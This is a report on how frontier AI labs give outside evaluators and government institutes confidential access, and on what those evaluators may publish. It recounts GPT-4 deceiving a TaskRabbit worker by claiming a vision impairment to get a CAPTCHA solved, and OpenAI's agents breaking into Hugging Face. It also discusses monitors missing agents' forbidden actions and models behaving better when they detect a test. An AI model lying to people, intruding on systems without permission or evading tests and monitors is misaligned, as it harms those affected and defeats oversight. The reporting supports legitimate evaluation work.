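# Outside evaluators and government institutes with confidential access to frontier AI labs: what they learn and what they may publish

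## Who gets privileged access to frontier labs, and how the practice began

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since the run-up to GPT-4's launch in March 2023, some of them have let a few outside organisations test models before release. These evaluators are mostly small research groups, plus two government institutes, one British and one American. They learn things about the models that customers, journalists and most legislators never see, but they sign contracts that limit what they can disclose. An evaluator that can report a dangerous ability only to the lab still helps the lab, but whether anyone else learns of it has varied from year to year and from contract to contract.

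### What the public, the evaluators and the employees can see

The public can use a released model, with the lab's safeguards on, through an app or an API, which lets a program send the model questions and collect its answers. The public can also read the system card, the document in which the lab reports the model's tests and safeguards at release. The lab decides what goes into it.

Testing a released product has limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that safeguards can hide a model's underlying capabilities, and that query caps can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics. Testing that starts after release also comes too late to influence the release. That is the reason for pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before the public gets it.

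Employees have the most access. OpenAI's researchers work with training data, source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can also talk directly to the engineer who did the work.

Evaluators with intermediate access get models or information that the public lacks, under restrictions that employees do not face. In practice, their access has usually been closer to the public's than to an employee's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the deepest access its authors knew of in outside assessments up to January 2026. Evaluators had tested models through an API, including "helpful-only" versions that answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. They had read some internal documentation and the chain of thought,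 the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which labs often summarise or hide from ordinary users. They had also conducted one staff interview and received some private assurances from companies on specific points. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators and would gain from deeper access, but their work also lets them know how little there was. Time was also short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most people who evaluate frontier models get only the access that any user has.

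Evaluators usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before they get access. This contract forbids them to reveal what the lab marks or treats as confidential. One contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) counts the evaluator's own work product and the contract's terms as confidential. Evaluators also add their own restrictions. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, including which developer built it, and they refer to it by codename.

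### The organisations that get in

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. It has mostly measured what agents can do, but more recently it has also examined whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

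Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions. In its latest work with OpenAI, ITPro reports, it will also assess whether the lab's safeguards would catch a scheming model. Transluce's job at OpenAI is to look for gaps in the lab's own tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers want). SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, and OpenAI used its Virology Capabilities Test among the outside evaluations of GPT-5.

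The Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), part of that advocacy group's scoring of the labs, credits Anthropic with giving employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. That is far more access than the assessors in Brundage and colleagues' list had, but Greenblatt got it as a safety researcher, not as a reviewer of the company. He now appears on METR's staff list, which suggests how small the field is. Redwood has since moved into investigation as well. With METR, it documented how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, as described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

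The two government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Both test models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* confirms that its own agreements are voluntary. Brundage and colleagues found that when labs share non-public information with evaluators of any kind, the tests mostly concern biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception by the model. Few evaluators examine how the company is run.

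### Why labs open the door, and why only partly

OpenAI says it involves outsiders because they protect it against confirming its own beliefs and because their involvement builds trust. The second reason has some basis, since a lab profits from releasing a model and also decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. A customer or an insurer has good reason to trust a clean result from such a team less than the same result from someone who gains nothing from the launch.

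Outsiders also know things that labs don't. The same authors report that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems in pre-deployment tests, which the developers fixed before release. Governments also hold classified knowledge about weapons, which gives them a further advantage, at least in principle. A government tester could tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is accurate enough to be dangerous, while a lab's own staff may have no lawful way to check.

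Against this stand three worries that Charnock and colleagues set out in some detail.

- **Trade secrets.** Even modest access can leak them. Some interfaces return log-probabilities, numbers that show how likely the model considered each possible next word, and a skilled tester can work backwards from these to details of the model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several labs may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.
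- **Misuse.** A helpful-only model would assist a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack, and a tester who studies the safety filters learns how to get around them.
- **Staff time.** Somebody at the lab has to set up the access, secure it and answer questions.

Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of the security risks of outside access with controlled interfaces, audit trails, NDAs and a dedicated liaison, all of which other industries already use. They may well be right about the technical risks. But they also count damage to a lab's reputation as a security risk if worrying behaviour by a model became public, and no secure interface removes that risk. The public loses little if a lab keeps its design secrets hidden, but it may need to know about worrying behaviour, and a confidentiality clause broad enough to cover design secrets will often cover findings about that behaviour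 too.

The worry about staff time has some basis in Anthropic's early work with METR, which Anthropic said took significant science and engineering support. Someone familiar with the arrangement gave fairly mundane reasons: Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models while METR wanted the models continuously available, and both organisations kept changing their points of contact.

### The pilots of 2023

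METR began as ARC Evals, a project led by the researcher Beth Barnes at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The project's first partners were OpenAI and Anthropic. It investigated whether a model could "autonomously replicate", meaning keep running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

The testers gave the model a task, such as installing an open-source language model on a server, along with instructions for using tools like a web browser and a machine that could run code. The model wrote its next action. If the action was safe and legal, the testers carried it out and told the model the result, and the model chose again. If the action could do real harm, they simulated the result. When a model sent an email, for example, a researcher received it and replied as the target. The testers noted where the model got stuck, adjusted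 the instructions a little and tried again.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes ARC's tests of GPT-4 before its release. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding traces on a server. The best-known task involved TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model asked a worker there to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Overall, though, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves.

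The tests behind that finding were limited. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) on the tasks in question, which might have improved the results. It also never had the version that OpenAI released. That version handled longer texts and solved problems better, and both improvements were relevant to the tests. OpenAI disclosed these limits and wrote that ARC would need to test the final model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgement. Yet the overview at the front of the same document gives the conclusion that the current model is "probably not yet capable" of autonomous replication. Someone who read only the overview would have been more confident in that conclusion than the tests justified.

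ARC Evals described its work on its website as early-stage and experimental, and said it had not yet completed an authoritative evaluation of any model. Some outsiders still came to believe that the group, by then called METR, had official oversight of the labs and would raise the alarm if it found something bad.

METR eventually corrected this in a statement, saying that it had not audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. The exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations, and METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Nobody had formally expected the results to influence the decision to release. All of the work was under NDA, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the labs. If ARC's testers had found something alarming in early 2023, the contract would have let them tell only the company that had built the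 model. ARC did publish its own report on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, the earliest evaluation listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but under the terms METR described, it needed the labs' agreement to do so.

### The gap that followed

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the labs' safety practices, reviewed the public record and found that the labs hardly used outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The only recent pre-release sharing he could find was by Google DeepMind with the UK institute, and he judged it minimal.

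He later had to correct the post because he had missed that Google had also given outside groups several weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the option of turning the safety filters down or off. His oversight is understandable, since Google did not name those groups, and Brundage and colleagues describe leaving testers unnamed as Google DeepMind's general practice.

Stein-Perlman also distinguished between red teaming and outside evaluation, which labs' announcements tend to blur together. In red teaming, a lab invites people with relevant expertise to spend perhaps ten hours each trying to provoke bad behaviour. In an outside evaluation, as he used the term, a team brings a set of tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to build. Although these figures are rough guesses, many red teamers are no substitute for one prepared team. OpenAI's "more than 50 experts" on GPT-4 mostly did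 red teaming.

METR's list of evaluation reports supports the main finding. After the entry for GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, it has nothing until GPT-4o in August 2024, a gap of almost seventeen months. The list covers only published reports, so METR may have done private work in between. From August 2024 until September 2026, the list has eleven entries marked as partnerships with a developer. That marking does not always mean METR had access before release. GPT-4o, for example, had been on the market since May 2024 when METR published its report on it.

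Labs later fixed some of the defects of 2023. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, which ARC never got for GPT-4. By late 2026, six METR researchers had Anthropic laptops, office space and close to an employee's access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI had by then agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examine some of the internal material that its own researchers use.

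## Agreeing the terms: access, payment and the right to publish

Few outsiders knew the terms of the 2023 pilots at the time. By the autumn of 2026, labs and evaluators were publishing summaries of their agreements. The contracts remain private, but the summaries are detailed enough to compare with one another and with what the labs' chief executives promised that September.

### What an agreement has to settle

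The lab and the evaluator first have to agree on what the evaluator may look at. For an ordinary pre-deployment test, that means a model and perhaps some documents. An embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the lab with access close to that of its staff, requires broader access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests this could include monitoring systems, training environments, internal models, staff interviews, meetings, messaging channels, logs of what AI agents did, and incident reports. It says evaluators should see whatever the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. It also recommends that the lab grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give the evaluator.

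That default matters because nobody knows at signing what an investigation will need. An evaluator may learn from a log about a monitoring tool that the contract doesn't mention. With an employee's access they can open it, but with only a list of approved items they would have to ask the lab and wait.

Agreements can run for a fixed period, for as long as the work takes, or without an end date. The first embedded assessments were short. One METR researcher had three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, and a team from METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team was first given two days on site, and OpenAI then invited it back twice. Evaluators on a short visit can find a flaw, but they will have left by the time the lab says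 it has fixed it. Partly for this reason, Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessment to be continuous. They also list unannounced visits as an option, which would at least stop a lab from tidying up beforehand.

To protect confidential information, the lab can also supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take out of the building, vet them, and impose a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, describes two measures under discussion in 2026. Lab employees would watch embedded teams as they worked, and nobody embedded at one lab could work at another at the same time. Both measures would protect trade secrets but somewhat weaken the assessment, because an engineer is less likely to speak frankly with a minder in the room and the field is too small for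 every lab to have its own evaluators.

The contract also has to protect both sides legally. An evaluator who publishes something the lab considers confidential may face a claim for breach of contract, so it needs to know in advance what it can publish without legal risk. The lab may fear that evaluators will find wrongdoing and that a court will later order them to disclose what they know. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on how to handle such orders.

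Labs and evaluators have argued most openly about publication. An approval right lets the lab block a report, while a redaction right lets it remove only specified kinds of information. Suppose an evaluator finds that a lab's monitoring system misses one in five of its agents' forbidden actions. A lab with an approval right can hold the report back until the evaluator softens that finding, whereas one with a narrow redaction right can remove details of how the monitor works but not the miss rate. If the contract defines confidential information broadly, though, the lab could redact the miss rate too, because it is non-public information about the lab's systems.

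Charnock and colleagues therefore want the right to redact to be narrow and the evaluator to keep editorial control. They also want the evaluator to tell readers whether the redacted passages matter to its conclusions. Under their proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, including any recommendations that the lab had not yet acted on.

Negotiating these terms from scratch takes time, and a small nonprofit has little bargaining power against a company that can refuse it access. To help, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has produced a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One of these is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator can cite this condition in a negotiation, but the lab could easily disagree about what is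 sufficient. The Forum has since also endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for their credibility.

### The Access Levels

EU rules are similarly vague. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code allows this to mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative processes, but doesn't explain what any of them involves. In a January 2026 paper on dangerous capability tests, Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, one for each of these standards. The matching is their own reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change over time.

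Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. At AL1 they have black-box access and minimal information. They send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. If the model gives a working method for a difficult step, they have found a danger. If it doesn't, the chain of thought may show whether it didn't know the answer or declined to give it. But the evaluators can't conclude much from failure, because a model that gets the step wrong a hundred times might get it right on the next try, and they can't see how close it came.

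AL2 adds grey-box access, which means a limited view of the model's internals, and substantial information from the lab. Log-probabilities might reveal that the model had a one in 500 chance of giving the right answer. An evaluator who tried a hundred times would probably not see that answer, but a determined user who tried thousands of times probably would. The lab's test records might also show that its staff never tested the model with a biology database attached. Evaluators at this level still can't see what the model would do after further training.

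At AL3, evaluators have white-box access, so they can examine the model's internal activity in full and fine-tune the model themselves. The lab also gives them comprehensive information about it. They could train it on virology papers and find that it now gets the step right most of the time, which would be a strong reason to worry about theft of the model. ARC did not have this kind of access to GPT-4 in 2023. Even with this access, evaluators cannot learn from examining the model whether anyone at the lab reads the alerts from the lab's monitoring system.

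The length of access also affects what evaluators can test. With more than 20 working days, they can design tests for the particular model, find the bugs in them and run them again, while those with less than a week mostly have to use tests they already have.

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. They suggest AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step-change or when the decision to release depends on the results. But someone has to judge the size of the jump before testing begins, and under a voluntary agreement that will usually be the lab. If the lab underrates its own model, it will choose the access level least likely to reveal the mistake.

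### What the chief executives promised

The Access Levels cover tests of a model, but the events of 2026 shifted attention to the companies themselves. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing at OpenAI, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the advance of its models, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them. He saw them as a way to verify that labs follow their stated safety practices, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft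 expressed general support. Later that month six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

In the negotiations that followed, the labs were less generous than they had promised to be. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, The Indian Express reported. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one of them.

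These sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed the description, but their replies confirm part of it. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A lab with such a contract can therefore truthfully say that it has no right to approve a report, even if it can block publication of much of the evidence in it.

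### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

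CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions, which they may publicly dispute. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far.

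SecureBio has the most limited terms. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting small makes some sense with a new evaluator that doesn't yet know the company's systems. But it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides whether this review is published and whether SecureBio gets better terms.

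METR's six staff have much more freedom, with access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to UA.News, these include customer data, information protected by attorney-client privilege, and details of model architecture. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted.

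The new terms give METR more freedom to publish than it had earlier in the year. The labs that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR wrote a private report for each lab, and the labs then approved which non-public facts could go into the public version. Under the new terms, METR can publish a fact unless Anthropic can place it in one of the listed categories.

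In return, the team accepts tighter confidentiality. Binding agreements cover its members, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees.

The exception for model architecture may prove awkward, because some questions about architecture are safety questions. If a lab designed a model that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text, its chain of thought would be a poorer guide to what it was doing, and a risk assessor would need to know that. Anthropic's reason for the exception is the familiar worry about evaluators who also work for other labs. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, though Anthropic decides whether they do.

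Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company. He says large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice behind them, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's flow of documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, was delighted that a company would volunteer for such scrutiny at all. Another weakness of the comparison is that a bank can't ask its legally mandated examiners to leave, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

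### OpenAI's agreements

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI named its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has its own terms.

Apollo Research's terms are the most developed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, or the controls on either. They will investigate four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether anyone monitoring a model would notice the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on the training question and another on the other three.

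OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Apollo calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

The rule on what employees say is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found its own proof, such as a gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could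 disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers probably wouldn't learn what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

This rule has some justification, because engineers sometimes misremember things or speak loosely, and a company can fairly object to a chance remark being published as established fact. Written confirmation also gives readers stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation. But the rule makes it hardest to publish information that only staff can supply, such as whether managers overrode a warning, because there may be no record of it that Apollo can access.

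OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't discuss a concern privately with Apollo. METR had asked labs for private staff interviews a month earlier.

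Transluce's pilot is smaller. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure). They will have access to a handful of models, with raw chains of thought, and to many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They will also see some of OpenAI's safety case documentation, the company's written argument that a model is safe enough. This looks like black-box access to the models, with far more information than AL1 would provide.

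Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can go to the committee directly.

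The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. Its public findings will cover only released models, while the Safety and Security Committee gets the unredacted version. The embedded assessments came about largely because of what OpenAI's agents did during internal testing, but the public will learn nothing about this subject from Transluce, even if the pilot goes well.

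METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run, and it can sample the checkpoints and read the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. A second assessment, of the monitoring systems themselves, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing its scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the alignment assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

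Goodfire will monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers debug unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. An organisation that helps to fix a training run is badly placed to tell the public whether the run is safe.

The table compares the three agreements whose published terms are the most complete. It draws on accounts by CNA, Clubic, Apollo Research, Transluce, thezvi and Mother Jones.

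| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert alignment or controls | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| People and time | Six staff; Amodei has promised an ongoing arrangement | Six staff for four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
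| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
| What the lab can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that is technically infeasible to share or raises security or intellectual property concerns | Anything beyond the agreed list |
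| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; with others, Apollo must first involve OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Limits on publishing | No veto; redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Redaction of confidential information; no staff statements without attestation or independent proof | Redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
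| What the evaluator can say about redactions | That they are excessive, without revealing the content | How they affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The written agreements let all three evaluators tell readers when redactions have damaged a report. They differ far more in what the evaluators will see and in how much the lab can classify as confidential. In Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, "other non-public information" could cover nearly everything Transluce learns there. A later section covers how labs have used such rights in finished reports.

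### Does OpenAI's offer match Altman's pledge?

Many safety researchers immediately said that it doesn't. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

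Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat, thezvi reports. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access. The three are in dispute with OpenAI, which had accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, so readers may want to discount their view a little. Employees who know why the three were fired may also be careful about what they tell an assessor, even one on the approved list.

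OpenAI responds that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing its safety claims. The company also told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds the link plausible but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge.

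The best evidence on the question comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce had just negotiated the deal and hopes for a larger one next year, so it had no reason to understate its access. OpenAI has not yet given evaluators employee-like access in any ordinary sense of the words. Whether it has broken its promise depends on what follows the pilots, and so far only Transluce's follow-up has a planned date.

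Mowshowitz also faults the four assessments for not checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators mainly for this kind of check, and METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices. Even an assessor with full access to OpenAI might not answer that question if its agreement covered something else.

Anthropic's agreement comes much closer to what both men promised. But only one evaluator has those terms, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has said that its report will describe its scope, access and other limitations, so readers will be able to check the company's account against METR's.

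### Who pays, and who else has a stake

An evaluator that depends on a lab's money has a reason to please it. METR therefore takes no payment for its risk assessments, which include its capability tests and its reviews of labs' own risk reports. According to its *Featured Research*, METR does accept access and tokens (the units of text by which labs measure and bill the use of their models) from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

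Free model usage is worth a significant amount of money to a group that runs models for long hours on difficult tasks. But it is a weaker financial tie to the lab than a fee, because the evaluator uses it up doing the work.

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it has chosen is Accenture, which it pays and which was already a business partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Evaluators have objected to ties of this kind in an open letter. Accenture is large enough not to depend on any one client, so the arrangement may comply with the rule as worded. But a harsh report could put Accenture's business with Anthropic at risk, while METR has nothing comparable to lose.

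A conflict of interest can arise without a fee, as with Goodfire. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a start-up that a lab might one day buy has a reason to want the lab's good opinion. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which are the usual remedies.

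Labs choose which organisations get access, and sometimes which individuals. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Such vetting is normal for people who handle secrets, but it would be a problem if a lab used it to keep out a known critic, and outsiders could not easily find out. Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the lab to invite it back.

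The argument for having labs pay evaluators is that the alternative relies on donors and very few people. METR is unusually well funded. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, and earlier received support through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. Smaller groups can't count on sums like that, and donors can change their minds or have their own views about AI. Even METR has only six people at Anthropic. If every frontier lab is to be assessed continuously, or to have the annual independent audit that Illinois now requires of large developers, somebody will have to pay for many more evaluators than philanthropy supports today, and the labs have the money. An industry levy distributed by a third party would make an evaluator's income less dependent on the lab it assesses, but under the agreements of 2026 each lab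 still picks its own evaluators and settles the terms with them directly.

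## Finding out what the lab knows and checking what it says

Even with good terms of access, evaluators depend on the lab for almost everything they learn. The lab supplies the model, writes the documents and employs the people who answer questions. Evaluators can run their own tests, but they still have to trust that they have the right model and that nobody has left out anything important. Much of their work therefore goes into checking what the lab gives them.

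### Systems, staff and documents

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's sources into the lab's infrastructure, its staff and its documentation. Infrastructure includes the models, and an evaluator inside a lab can examine ones that no customer can use. In autumn 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Including unreleased models raised the estimated rate of improvement from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the unreleased models don't fit the argument that progress had continued at its usual rate apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Someone who looked only at released models could still make that argument. Evaluators can also test a lab's safeguards from the inside, and METR staff have found weaknesses in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI this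 way.

A lab could instead build a copy of its systems for evaluators who work remotely. But labs keep changing their models' tools and permissions, so the copy may soon differ from the original, and Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders would find this hard to verify. Even tests of the real model can mislead evaluators. The model may behave better when it detects a test, and its chain of thought may look innocent only because training discouraged it from writing anything suspicious.

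The people who build and run safety systems know things that are never written down, such as what they assumed when they designed a monitor or how they think it might fail. Charnock and colleagues add that employees may tell an evaluator on site about concerns they haven't raised with their managers. But staff can be wrong about their own work. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. The employees may also have misjudged their speedup, because people are poor at guessing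 how long a job would have taken without help. An evaluator who had only the interviews could have greatly overestimated Anthropic's progress.

Documents can reveal doubts that a lab leaves out of its public statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Readers of the public report couldn't tell that the estimate was so close to two.

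Documents are weak evidence on their own because the lab decides what to record and which records to share. A lab may truthfully write that it has found no worrying incidents, but that means little if nobody looked very hard. To address this, METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and then share them with reviewers.

Because each source has weaknesses, evaluators learn most when they can compare them. An evaluator who has read that a monitor covers all of the lab's agents can ask an engineer whether it does, and look at the monitor's records. Charnock and colleagues think this is easier on site, where evaluators can notice omissions by comparing what the lab tells them with what they observe.

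### Reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report

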